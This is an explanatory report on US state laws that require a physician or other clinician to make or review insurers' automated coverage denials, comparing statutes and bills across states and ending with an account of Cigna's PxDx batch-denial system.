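# Physician review of automated health care decisions: the state laws and the case for and against them

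## Automated health care decisions and the rules that require a person to review them

An automated health care decision is a decision about a patient's coverage or treatment that software makes or recommends to the person who makes it. In the United States, the most contested ones are those of health insurers. Insurers pay for care that the plan covers and that meets the standard of medical necessity, which the plan's terms and the law together define. They apply that standard to millions of claims a year and have long used software to do so. Since 2024, a growing number of states have passed statutes that require a physician or another clinician to make, or at least review, some of these decisions. Legislators worry most about refusals to cover care.

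Hospitals and clinics also use software, such as clinical decision support systems, which give clinicians predictions or recommendations about a patient's care, for instance by marking a suspicious spot on a scan. States have passed laws on software used in patient care, mostly in mental health, but the rules on human review are most extensive for coverage decisions.

### From a doctor's order to a paid claim

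When a doctor orders an MRI scan for a patient with months of back pain, the clinic's staff usually check whether the patient's health plan requires prior authorization before booking the scan. Prior authorization is the insurer's decision, made before the care is given, on whether to cover it. If the plan requires it, the clinic sends a request with the diagnosis, the proposed service and the doctor's notes. AI may have helped write some of this material. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organization, clinicians now use AI "scribes" to write up visits and generative tools to produce material for the request itself.

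At the insurer, a program first checks routine matters, such as whether the patient is a member and whether the request is complete. The insurer then reviews whether the care is medically necessary. This check, which can take place before, during or after care, is called utilization review, though state and federal definitions vary. An automated decision tool, meaning software that makes or recommends a decision, with or without machine learning, compares the request with the insurer's criteria or with past cases. It may approve the request immediately, deny it, or pass it to a nurse or physician, perhaps with a recommendation. KFF reports that AI systems can help insurers sort requests and make coverage decisions "often without any human involvement in the process".

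An adverse determination is any decision by an insurer to deny, reduce, delay or change coverage of the care that a doctor requested. For example, an insurer makes an adverse determination when it offers six sessions of physical therapy instead of the scan the doctor requested.

Federal law lets a patient with private insurance appeal a denial by asking the insurer to reconsider, and then by taking the case to a reviewer independent of the plan, which is called external review. Some software tools now write the appeal letter from the patient's records, the plan documents and the clinical guidelines, and a few charge a fee. But an appeal takes time, and the patient may go without the scan in the meantime, which may be part of why legislators have targeted denials as well as appeals.

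If the scan goes ahead, the clinic submits a claim, a bill that identifies the service by a standard code, and the insurer decides whether to pay and how much. Software checks the code and looks for signs of fraud. The insurer can also downcode the claim, which means changing its billing code to one that pays less. For a hospital stay, the insurer may also review the stay while it is going on (concurrent review) and decide how many more days to cover.

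Most of the state statutes apply to only one step in this process, the adverse determination on medical necessity. They may not cover denials on other grounds. For example, a denial because the plan excludes a service involves no judgment about the patient's condition, and KFF points out that the laws do not necessarily cover it.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Claims software was making decisions long before insurers advertised it as AI. Much of it is rule-based, meaning that a person writes down conditions and the program applies them. A rule for the back scan might approve the request if the notes record six weeks of physical therapy without improvement, or any sign of nerve damage, and otherwise send it to a nurse. Anyone with access can read such a rule, and a doctor can dispute it. Its mistakes come from what its author failed to anticipate.

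In machine learning, developers don't write the criteria. They fit a model to past claims and their outcomes, and the model returns a prediction, such as the chance that a reviewer would approve a request. The model may find patterns that people writing rules would have missed, but it will also learn the errors in past decisions. If an insurer used to refuse too many back scans, a model that predicts the insurer's decisions will predict refusals for scans that should be approved. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) describes a commercial algorithm for managing patients' care that gave Black patients the same risk scores as White patients who were less sick. The algorithm used past spending to measure need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable conditions.

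Current tools often mix the two methods, matching patterns in a large dataset while also applying fixed coverage rules. Fixed rules can also harm patients on their own. The US Department of Labor brought a case against a large third-party administrator (a company that handles claims for employers' plans), alleging that it denied claims automatically and in bulk, without reviewing medical necessity in each case. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI. The settlement set up a fund for the affected patients. The distinction between rules and learned models therefore matters less to patients who are denied coverage than to the people drafting a statute, who have to decide whether a law that refers only to "AI" would cover enough.

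### How much insurers use these tools

The most detailed figures come from the insurers. In 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state insurance regulators, published a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states, and 84 percent said they used AI or machine learning somewhere in their product lines. This figure is widely cited, but it is weak evidence about denials because it covers everything from marketing to fraud detection.

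*Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a Kansas Legislative Research Department briefing for the state's legislators, reports on AI use by companies that sell individual major medical insurance, the comprehensive kind that people buy for themselves. Of these companies, 71 percent were using or exploring AI for utilization management, 68 percent for approving prior authorizations, 61 percent for disease management programs, about half for detecting fraud, and 45 percent for sales and marketing. Twelve percent were using or exploring it for denying prior authorizations.

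That last figure bears most directly on the state laws. It includes companies that were only exploring the idea, so the share with a denial tool in operation may be smaller. But companies may underreport their most controversial practice to their own regulators. A company can also truthfully report that none of its software denies requests while software has a good deal of influence over who gets a denial. When a tool approves the easy requests by itself, the human reviewer sees only those the software would not approve, and knows it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could then make the reviewer more likely to deny them.

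Claims that AI has increased denials go further than the evidence. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 61 percent of physicians were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing prior authorization denials, but this figure measures concern rather than the number of denials. The advocacy group Public Citizen asserts in the introduction to its tracker of state bills, *State Legislation Regulating Use of AI in Healthcare Coverage Decisions*, that AI has increased denials, often wrongful ones, but it gives no figures there. Many insurers made a voluntary pledge in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical questions.

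Most states that wanted a firmer requirement have adopted a sole-basis rule, which forbids an insurer to deny care based only on an automated tool's output. Some go further and allow only a clinician to decide to deny care. Both approaches put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before an automated decision takes effect. That act is often a sign-off, a clinician's recorded approval of a single decision. A few laws also require the reviewer to be a clinical peer, someone licensed in the same or a similar field as the clinician who requested the care, though states define the term differently. One crude measure of whether these rules change outcomes is the override rate, the share of automated recommendations that the reviewer changes. It is crude because a rate near zero could equally mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers are inattentive.

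### South Carolina's three bills

South Carolina has considered a physician-review rule since 2025 but has not enacted one. The first bill's title does not match its text, so the details are easy to get wrong.

Senator Sabb introduced the South Carolina General Assembly's *S. 443* (2025) on March 11. Its title describes it as a bill "to require a licensed physician to supervise and review" coverage decisions that come from an automated tool, but the section it would add to the state code never mentions a physician. That section would require a "health care professional" to "supervise and meaningfully review" coverage decisions made with automated tools when an insurer uses those tools to inform a decision to modify or deny a request for authorization before or during care. Whether a nurse or a pharmacist could do the review would depend on a definition that the bill borrows from another part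 of the code.

S. 443 does not define "meaningfully" and sets no penalties of its own. One subsection forbids any action on coverage decisions based solely on AI or automated tools. Approvals are coverage decisions too, so read literally, the subsection would hold up automatic approvals as well as automatic denials, which the sponsor almost certainly did not intend. The duty to review does not cover claims submitted after care has been provided. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Banking and Insurance the day it was introduced, and the bill's record shows no later action.

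Senators Leber, Blackmon and Devine introduced a fuller measure, the South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 920* (S. 920), on February 11, 2026. A week later Representative Guffey and nine co-sponsors introduced a House companion with the same provisions, the South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5206* (2026). S. 443 depends on a definition of AI, but these bills apply to an insurer that uses "artificial intelligence, an algorithm, or other software tool", which is broad enough to cover older rule-based programs. A "licensed physician or other healthcare professional" who is competent to evaluate the software's conclusion must always make the decision to deny, reduce or defer a request, whereas S. 443 would have required the clinician to supervise and review it. Neither version requires the clinician to be a physician.

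The 2026 bills would also require insurers to tell enrollees about the software, to certify each year that it meets certain fairness and accuracy standards, and to disclose, when asked, what share of requests for a given service they deny, reduce, modify or defer. Insurers would have to base each determination on the patient's own history and circumstances. The Department of Insurance could notify an insurer of a suspected violation, wait up to thirty days for a response, and hold a hearing if the response is unsatisfactory. After a hearing, it could impose a plan of correction. The state's disciplinary measures for insurers would apply only to repeat violations.

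Of the three bills, only S. 920 got out of committee. The Banking and Insurance Committee reported it favorably on April 30, 2026, and the last action listed on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *S 920* (2026), is the correction of a clerical error on May 6. The South Carolina Senate's *Calendar of the Senate of the State of South Carolina* (2026) for August 25 listed the bill as contested by Senator Turner and still awaiting its second reading, so it had not yet passed the Senate. Leber also proposed a South Carolina Senate amendment that would have added the same text to another bill. H. 5206 was last listed in the House Committee on Labor, Commerce and Industry, where it was sent the day it was introduced.

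All three bills belong to the 2025–2026 session. Bills that do not pass by the end of a two-year session lapse, so supporters would have to file again for 2027. Legislators may be better prepared by then, since both chambers have set up special committees on AI, as Schechter (2026) reported for South Carolina Public Radio in *SC lawmakers start new committee to tackle AI regulations*. The Senate's committee was swearing in witnesses on September 16. Members filed early bills for the last two sessions between December 5 and December 16, according to the South Carolina Legislature's *Prefiled Legislation* page, so a successor is most likely to appear in December 2026.

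### The laws that did pass

A federal rule on automated coverage decisions came before the state laws. It took effect in January 2024 and allows Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits, to use algorithms in these decisions. It also requires the plans to judge medical necessity by the individual's circumstances and to have a physician or another suitable health care professional review denials. State insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and by early April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it. The bulletin states that existing insurance law still applies to all insurers when AI supports a decision. Because the bulletin is guidance, it should not be counted as a statute.

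California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025. As in South Carolina, the short title slightly overstates the law, because the final decision on medical necessity may be made by a licensed physician or by another licensed provider who is competent in the clinical issues. The act applies before, during and after care. It requires automated tools to draw on the patient's own clinical history and to stay open to inspection by state agencies.

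In 2025 Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed California. Public Citizen's tracker, last updated on October 27, 2025, has more than fifty entries, but only five, including California's, became law. Governors vetoed two of the bills. Seven of the entries are from Texas, and one of those, SB 815, became law. It is among the strictest, barring insurers from using AI to make adverse determinations on medical necessity and allowing AI only for administrative support and fraud detection.

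The 2026 sessions produced the largest group of these laws so far. Alabama, where three bills had failed the year before, enacted SB 63. Washington passed SB 5395, which had carried over from 2025. Utah's SB 319 passed the House 69 to 1, according to the Better Utah Institute's tracker. Iowa was more permissive, expressly allowing an algorithm to carry out the initial review of a request but forbidding an insurer to use AI as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it.

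The number of laws depends on the list. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), a law and consulting firm's newsletter from the summer, both include Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois and Utah. Becker's also lists Iowa and Washington, while Manatt includes Minnesota and Indiana. Manatt gives a total of six new laws on insurers' use of AI but discusses seven states, with Illinois and Indiana included for downcoding. South Carolina is on neither list, as one would expect. Public Citizen's list also omits an older Illinois law. According to KFF, that law lets only a clinical peer make an adverse determination on medical necessity and does not allow an automated process to make it alone.

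Thirteen states have passed a statute that bars insurers from leaving medical necessity denials to software or requires a clinician to make or review them. Ten of those states had such a law in force by December 5, 2026, and the laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027. The table below counts each state once, however many bills it has passed, and excludes guidance. It also excludes laws that deal only with downcoding, because they govern how much an insurer pays for care that has already happened. Including Indiana's downcoding law would bring the total to fourteen states.

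| State | Bill | Effective date | Core duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | Physician or other competent licensed provider makes the final decision on medical necessity |
| Texas | SB 815 | September 1, 2025 | No adverse determinations by AI |
| Maryland | HB 820 | October 1, 2025 | No denials by AI; tools must use the patient's own clinical information |
| Nebraska | LB 77 | January 1, 2026 | AI not the sole basis for denial, delay or change; disclosure |
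| Illinois | Utilization review law | In force by May 2026 | Clinical peer makes adverse determinations |
| Washington | SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | Physician or other health professional makes denials; AI not the sole means |
| Arizona | HB 2175 | July 1, 2026 | Provider independently reviews before a denial |
| Iowa | HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | AI may do the initial review but not be the sole basis for denial |
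| Minnesota | 2026 law | August 25, 2026 | No denial by AI without human review; disclosure |
| Alabama | SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | AI not the sole decision maker; disclosure |
| Colorado | HB 1139 | January 1, 2027 | Qualified professional reviews before a denial; periodic audits |
| Georgia | SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | Coverage decisions not based solely on AI or other software |
| Utah | SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | Reviewer uses independent medical judgment; disclosure |
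| Indiana (downcoding only) | 2026 law | July 1, 2026 | No downcoding by AI without a physician's oversight |
| Illinois (downcoding) | SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | A person makes or reviews every downcoding decision |

The count of thirteen states is best treated as a minimum, because seven legislatures, including those of California, Pennsylvania and Ohio, were still in session when Manatt Health published its newsletter, and several bills were awaiting a decision by New York's governor. The number of states is also a poor guide to the number of patients covered. Most American workers with insurance through an employer belong to a self-funded plan, which pays claims from the employer's own money and is largely outside state insurance law.

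## Choosing which decisions need review and who must do it

Drafters of a review rule have to choose early which of an insurer's decisions a person must make or check, and what qualifications that person needs. The thirteen states with a statute chose differently, often in wording that seems interchangeable but gives different results when applied to an actual denial.

### Software may approve but not deny

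Nearly all of the laws do not restrict automatic approvals. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) allows algorithms to "process and approve" requests for prior authorization but bars insurers from using them to deny care as medically unnecessary without human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* lets an AI system help with "expedited approvals". Illinois allows an "accredited automated process" to certify care, according to the *State AI health tracker*.

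California's law is less clear about whether software may approve requests automatically. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) lets a health plan's personnel approve a request and reserves medical denials and modifications for licensed professionals. But a later sentence also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for them, which would surely include approvals. Automatic approvals are probably still lawful, because that sentence refers back to the subdivision on denials, and the sentence before it bars software only from denying, delaying or modifying care. The legislature could have removed the doubt by writing "adverse determination" instead.

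Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's bill, justified the split partly by the volume of requests that insurers face (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in House committee*, 2026). A month later, Orwall also argued that only physicians should have the power to deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm" (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). The act, however, also lets other licensed health professionals deny care.

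A wrong denial leaves the patient without care, while a wrong approval makes the insurer pay for something that the patient's own doctor thought necessary. Insurers have a financial reason to look for wrong approvals even without a statute. Wrong approvals do some harm, since unnecessary surgery carries risks and everyone's premiums pay for it, but at least one clinician has already judged that the patient needs the care.

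When a law requires a clinician for denials but not for approvals, denials cost the insurer more to issue. For a cheap blood test, the clinician's time may cost more than the test, so an insurer that used to refuse such tests automatically would save money by paying for them. For a spinal operation, the insurer saves far more by denying the request than it spends on the review. The cost of review therefore discourages denials of cheap care, but for expensive care the rule's effect depends on how well the reviewer works. Neither Washington nor Colorado sets a minimum share of requests that software must approve. An insurer that dislikes the rule can cut back its automatic approvals and let requests wait, or refuse them on grounds that the law doesn't cover.

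Some bills would require people to review approvals too. Two nearly identical Pennsylvania bills would require a health care provider to review the patient's records before an insurer issues any determination, according to a comparison on Mondaq (2026), and an Oklahoma bill would require a "qualified human professional" to review every determination. South Carolina's S. 443, also a bill, would have a similar effect, perhaps by accident. Under any of these bills, a patient whose scan the software would have approved in seconds would have to wait for a person, with no obvious benefit to the patient.

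### Paperwork refusals, delays and partial approvals

Most of the laws apply only to denials for lack of medical necessity, so insurers may still use software to deny a request because of a plan exclusion or a missing document. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) gives doctors a right to discuss a denial with the insurer's reviewer, but forbids the discussion when the denial is based on a contract exclusion.

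Experimental treatment is harder to classify, because a policy may exclude it by contract but recognizing it takes medical knowledge. Texas law includes experimental and investigational care in its definition of an adverse determination. An early version of Arizona's law, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025), covered medical necessity, experimental status and "any other reason that involves the use of medical judgment". This broader test seems better, but the enacted version covers only medical necessity. California, Colorado and Nebraska use the phrase "in whole or in part", so an insurer cannot escape the rule by adding an administrative reason to a medical one.

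Washington State's act says AI may not be the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care, whatever the reason, but it applies the same limit to algorithms only for decisions based on medical necessity. Read literally, the act allows a program with fixed rules to reject a request by itself over a missing form but prohibits a machine-learning model from doing so. The drafters may not have intended this distinction.

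Utah lets software handle paperwork denials but requires insurers to disclose them. Under the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), an insurer must post information about denials that result from a provider's failure to submit a request or to meet the insurer's requirements. Insurers must also report each year how many requests they denied because the provider sent incomplete information. This reporting requirement predates the new reviewer rule, which takes effect in January 2027. If insurers respond to the rule by denying fewer requests on medical grounds and more over paperwork, the annual figures should show the change, at least until the reporting requirement expires in July 2029.

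An insurer can also hurt a patient by letting a request wait. California, Nebraska, Washington and the Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) all cover delay as well as denial. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* covers a "downgrade", which includes changing an urgent request to a standard one. But a patient would struggle to prove that the software caused a delay, because every request takes some time and the insurer can blame a long queue. The Nebraska Legislature added a more workable remedy. If the insurer's reviewers miss their deadline, the care counts as authorized, and nobody has to show what caused the delay. Once they have the necessary information, reviewers have 72 hours for an urgent request and seven days for any other.

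Partial approvals, such as physical therapy in place of a scan, need similar care. Washington counts authorizing a less intensive service as an adverse determination, which the patient can appeal, but its clause on who must decide mentions only denials. The Texas definition does not mention delay or modification, although an insurer that approves less than the doctor ordered has in effect found the rest unnecessary.

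### Downcoding

Downcoding reduces the clinic's payment without denying the patient care, and physicians' groups have campaigned against it. The American Medical Association's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) describes automated programs that cut physicians' payments "without justification or review of the patient's medical record". A model act on the Texas Medical Association's website would ban automated downcoding and leave the decision to a physician licensed in the state who practices the same specialty as the treating physician.

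Illinois started close to that model. The bill that senators introduced in February 2026 required a licensed physician of the same or similar specialty, according to Becker's *Illinois bill takes aim at AI-driven downcoding*. The act that passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*, lets software pick out claims that may deserve a lower code, but requires a "natural person" to make or review every decision. That person needs no license and must follow the standard coding guidelines and consider what the clinic put on the claim, but doesn't have to open the medical record. If the clinic disputes the result, a different person with experience providing the service must read the records.

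The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) allows any "employee or contractor of the insurer" to do the review, though RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) says the reviewer must be a health care professional and other accounts mention a physician. The reviewer must look at the patient's medical record, which is more than Illinois requires at the first stage.

The Indiana duty also applies only when the insurer downcodes "based on medical necessity". Insurers often downcode instead because the paperwork doesn't support the level of visit that the clinic billed. The review duty may not apply then, because the dispute is about coding and not about whether the patient needed the visit. A separate clause closes part of this gap by forbidding insurers to downcode solely because of the diagnosis code. Indiana also put a review duty on clinics, which may not use an automated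 tool to submit a claim unless a provider or someone else involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it.

### One denial under three wordings

The laws on medical necessity mostly rely on a sole-basis rule, a rule that only licensed professionals may deny care, a duty of independent judgment, or some combination of these. A hypothetical case shows how much these rules differ.

Suppose a clinic requests a back scan. Its notes record four weeks of physical therapy and, on the last page, new weakness in the patient's left foot, a possible sign of nerve damage. The insurer's software misses the last page and recommends a denial because the patient hasn't had six weeks of therapy. A physician on the insurer's staff, who has a suitable license and long experience with back problems, reads the recommendation and its one-line reason and denies the request without opening the notes.

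Under Nebraska's sole-basis rule, the patient could argue that the algorithm was the only ground for the denial, since the physician knew only what the software supplied. The insurer would reply that a physician decided. The Nebraska Legislature provided no test for resolving this dispute, and anything else the physician considered, even a glance at the diagnosis, would help the insurer, so the rule by itself would probably permit the denial.

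If a law required only that a licensed professional make any denial, a physician could deny care without considering the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history or the patient's individual circumstances. California and Washington forbid such a denial because they also require the professional to review and consider all three. A legislature that copied only the licensing requirement would have a much weaker law.

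Arizona and Utah require independent medical judgment. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the insurer's medical director must review each denial individually and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Utah's wording is almost the same, and a comparison in the National Law Review notes that "any other source" would include AI, so both states would forbid a denial based solely on an AI's recommendation. Utah makes an exception for a reviewer who doesn't know the patient's condition and consults a specialist who does. That reviewer need not exercise independent judgment but still may not rely solely on anyone's recommendation. It is unclear how a reviewer could defer to the specialist without relying solely on the specialist's recommendation.

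The results change if a nurse on the insurer's staff handles the case instead, reads every page, considers the patient's weak foot, and agrees with the software's recommendation to delay the scan.

| Rule | Physician denies without opening the notes | Nurse reads everything, then denies |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, sole-basis clause alone | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Nebraska, whole act | Probably allowed | Barred; a physician must deny another physician's request |
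| California | Barred | Allowed if the nurse is competent in the clinical issues |
| Washington | Barred | Allowed if within the nurse's scope of practice |
| Utah | Barred | Probably allowed if the nurse knows the condition |
| Arizona | Barred | Barred; the medical director must review |
| Texas | Probably barred | Uncertain |

Texas legislators changed the wording of their rule twice, which left it unclear whether software may recommend a denial to a reviewer. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* was an ordinary sole-basis rule when Senator Schwertner introduced it. A Senate substitute, also titled *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred insurers from using a tool to "suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" an adverse determination. The enacted text bars them from using a tool to "make, wholly or partly," an adverse determination. By dropping "suggest" and "recommend",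 legislators seem to have accepted that software may advise a reviewer. But a physician who follows the advice may have let the software make the decision "partly", and the act exempts only administrative support and fraud detection. A cautious insurer would not show its Texas reviewers any software recommendation to deny.

Georgia also changed its wording. An earlier text of the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444* had a sole-basis clause. Under the final version, *Senate Bill 444*, software may not issue an adverse determination until a person conducts a review "in which a clinical peer participates". The new wording requires someone with clinical training to be involved, but the section doesn't define participation, so the physician who clicked without opening the notes could claim to have participated.

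### Software that a definition leaves out

Now suppose the software in the back-scan case is an old rule-based program that denies any request with less than six weeks of therapy on record.

Alabama's definition of AI probably excludes an old program, because it covers only systems "capable of improving performance based upon learned experience" without much human oversight. It may even exclude a modern model that its developers trained once and then froze. This does limited harm, because the law also requires a physician or other health care professional to make every decision to deny, and that clause doesn't clearly depend on the use of AI. The duty to use the patient's own history applies only when an insurer uses AI, so an insurer with an old program could ignore that duty.

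Nebraska's sole-basis clause covers an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm". The act defines eighteen terms but not AI, so an insurer could argue that a fixed rule doesn't count. Here too, the separate requirement for a physician applies either way. Washington defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, and covers older programs with its sentence on algorithms. California avoided the question by regulating any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", and Texas defined an algorithm broadly enough to include almost any computerized procedure.

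South Carolina's S. 443 defines an automated decision-making tool more narrowly. The tool must use AI, and someone must have "specifically developed and marketed" it, or specifically modified it, to make consequential decisions or to be "a controlling factor" in them. An insurer could argue that a program that scores requests is not a controlling factor because a nurse looks at the score before anything happens. A tool that the insurer built for its own use and never marketed might not qualify. The bill's ban on acting "based solely" on AI results would still cover some of these tools, and its definition of AI is broad, so a court might count a rule-based program as AI. The two later South Carolina bills use wording close to California's.

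Arizona's act needs no definition of AI because it never mentions AI. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) reports that earlier versions focused on AI. The House version would have banned its use in medical denials. The final act regulates the denial and the person who makes it. Its phrase "any other source" covers a recommendation from a machine-learning model, a 2009 rule or an outside contractor. This wording is more durable than a definition that legislators would have to update as the software changes. The drawback is that the act does not require insurers to disclose their tools, so the state gets no information about them.

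### Physicians, peers and competent professionals

Arizona has the narrowest rule on who must review denials. Existing law required a medical director licensed in Arizona to issue and sign denials of prior authorization, according to a summary of the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*. The new act added requirements for individual review and independent judgment, which apply to both prior authorization and claims.

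Most of the others are more flexible. California, Washington and Alabama accept a physician or another qualified professional, and Colorado's list includes any "other regulated professional" who is competent in the clinical issues. Iowa requires a qualified reviewer or a clinical peer, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Alabama's standard of competence is unusual because the professional must be able to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's case. Utah requires no particular license for the first denial, but the reviewer must know about the condition or consult someone who does.

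Supporters of requiring a physician argue that the doctor who ordered the care deserves an answer from someone with equivalent training. But a medical license is a poor guide to whether a reviewer knows the subject. A rule that requires only a physician would let a retired dermatologist review a request for a back scan, but not a nurse practitioner with twenty years in a spine clinic. A pharmacist may be a better judge of a drug request than either. A rule that requires competence instead handles these cases better in principle, but the insurer is the first to decide who is competent, and patients have little way to check.

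One way to choose the reviewer is to require a matching specialty, but the match can be to the requesting doctor or to the patient's condition. If a family doctor orders a back scan, a peer of the requesting doctor is another family doctor, while a peer for the condition might be a neurologist or an orthopedic surgeon. The Nebraska Legislature defined a clinical peer as a provider in the same or a similar specialty that typically manages the condition or service under review. The District of Columbia is stricter. According to the *State AI health tracker*, its 2024 law, which never mentions AI, allows only a professional of the same specialty as the physician who manages the patient's condition to make an adverse determination.

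Strict matching is hard when a specialty has few members, because an insurer that must find one of them before denying anything will take longer or simply approve. Nebraska therefore lets a physician with appropriate training make the first denial, under the direction of one of the insurer's medical directors. An appeal goes to a physician who is board certified in the specialty or has experience treating the condition, and who had no direct part in the first decision. Utah also applies its strictest requirement to appeals, which only a physician may review, or a pharmacist if the dispute is about a drug. This arrangement uses scarce specialists where they are most likely to matter, but it doesn't help patients who never appeal.

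### Licenses and pay

States also differ on where the reviewer must be licensed. Nebraska and Utah accept a license from anywhere in the United States, which gives insurers a larger pool of reviewers. The reason for requiring a local license is that a state's medical board can discipline only the people it licenses. In California, each ordinary health plan must have a medical director with an unrestricted California license who is responsible for the review process, but the text requires only a license for individual reviewers. Insurers regulated under a separate code must meet the local-license requirement only if Californians make up at least half of their insured members nationwide, according to the text of *California SB 1120* (2024) reproduced by AGORA. A large national insurer could easily fall below that threshold.

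Whatever license the reviewers hold, the insurer usually pays them and gains when they deny requests. Nebraska bars a company that reviews requests for an insurer from being paid according to how many it denies, and from rewarding or penalizing reviewers for the number of denials they issue or uphold. A physician who hears an appeal there may have no financial interest in the outcome. The new Arizona provisions and the section that California amended contain no equivalent rules, although other laws in those states may address the issue.

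Nebraska's ban is worth copying, but it doesn't limit how fast reviewers must work, so an insurer could still set a quota of cases per hour. If a proper denial requires reading the notes and an approval doesn't, a reviewer who is behind can catch up by approving everything or by denying cases without reading the notes. The insurer would have a financial reason to tolerate the denials more than the approvals.

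### When a denial is not the practice of medicine

A license also matters because its holder can lose it. That threat weakens if the law doesn't regard a coverage denial as medical practice. South Carolina, where the physician-review measures are still only bills, has had a statute on this point since 2008. Under the South Carolina Code of Laws' *Coverage decisions not constituting practice of medicine* (2019), a medical necessity determination is not the practice of medicine when the insurer approves a covered benefit or denies a service because of what the plan includes or excludes. Nor is it the practice of medicine when a licensed physician denies a covered benefit, unless the physician ignored nationally recognized protocols or standards of care willfully and knowingly, through recklessness or gross negligence, or in bad faith solely to delay payment.

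South Carolina's 2008 section treats approvals and denials differently, as the newer laws do, but it came sixteen years before California's act. Any person or program can approve care without the approval counting as the practice of medicine. A denial of a covered benefit has the same protection only if a physician issues it. The section doesn't forbid a nurse or a program to issue a denial, and whether doing so is the practice of medicine depends on how state law defines that term. Because only a physician's denial is protected, insurers in South Carolina already have a reason to put a physician's name on medical denials. The 2026 bills would let another health care professional make the decision, but that reviewer would lack the physician's protection unless legislators also amended the 2008 section.

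The statute protects physicians broadly. Suppose it covered the doctor who denied the back scan without opening the notes, and that national guidelines call for a prompt scan when a patient has new weakness in a foot. The doctor didn't know that the guideline applied, and such ordinary carelessness wouldn't remove the protection. A complainant would have to show recklessness or gross negligence, and a habit of never opening the notes would be better evidence of that than a single case. A reviewer who faces an inquiry about practicing medicine can also move the case to the state's Administrative Law Court. The reviewer can recover attorney's fees if the court finds that the complaint was harassment or lacked a good-faith basis, a risk few patients would take over one scan.

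Under the Arizona House's version of the bill, a health care provider who denied a claim or a prior authorization without individually reviewing it would have committed "an act of unprofessional conduct", a finding that can lead to the loss of a license. The enacted law keeps the duty to review but omits that sentence. California and Washington instead require insurers to disclose information about the reviewer. A California denial must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor who receives it knows whom to call. A Washington insurer must list the credentials, board certifications and specialty of the provider who oversaw the decision, so the doctor can see whether that provider's specialty fits the case.

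## Defining what counts as a review

Whether a physician can lawfully sign a denial without opening the patient's notes depends on what counts as a review under the statute, and few legislatures have defined that. In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says most of the state legislation he has seen would require a person to sign off on an AI's proposal without specifying what that means. Schwarcz expects reviewers to grow lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests, a tendency researchers have tested for in experiments on automation bias.

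Georgia's legislators heard the same objection before they passed SB 444. In a House committee in March 2026, Representative Todd Jones warned that a clinical peer could "review it for a microsecond and sign it without truly making that review", WSB-TV reported. The final text requires a review in which a clinical peer "participates", which doesn't resolve that concern. After the governor signed the bill, its sponsor, Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, a retired orthopedic surgeon, told WSB Radio that anyone denying treatment must have "a human in the process". A peer who signs almost instantly would arguably meet that description. Jones was exaggerating, but perhaps not by much, since internal records from one of the country's largest insurers showed an average review time of 1.2 seconds.

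### Cigna's PxDx

In the fall of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for persistent bone pain. It confirmed the vitamin D deficiency that his doctor suspected. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. A Cigna medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that the same director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

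The letter came from a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. More than a decade earlier, a team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, had drawn up a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. When a claim came in, the program compared the code for the procedure with the code for the diagnosis. If the list paired them, Cigna paid automatically. Otherwise, the program sent the claim to a medical director as a denial to sign, and directors signed these in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

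According to the internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. If a few claims got a proper look, the others averaged even less than 1.2 seconds. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the counts in the company's spreadsheet were denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

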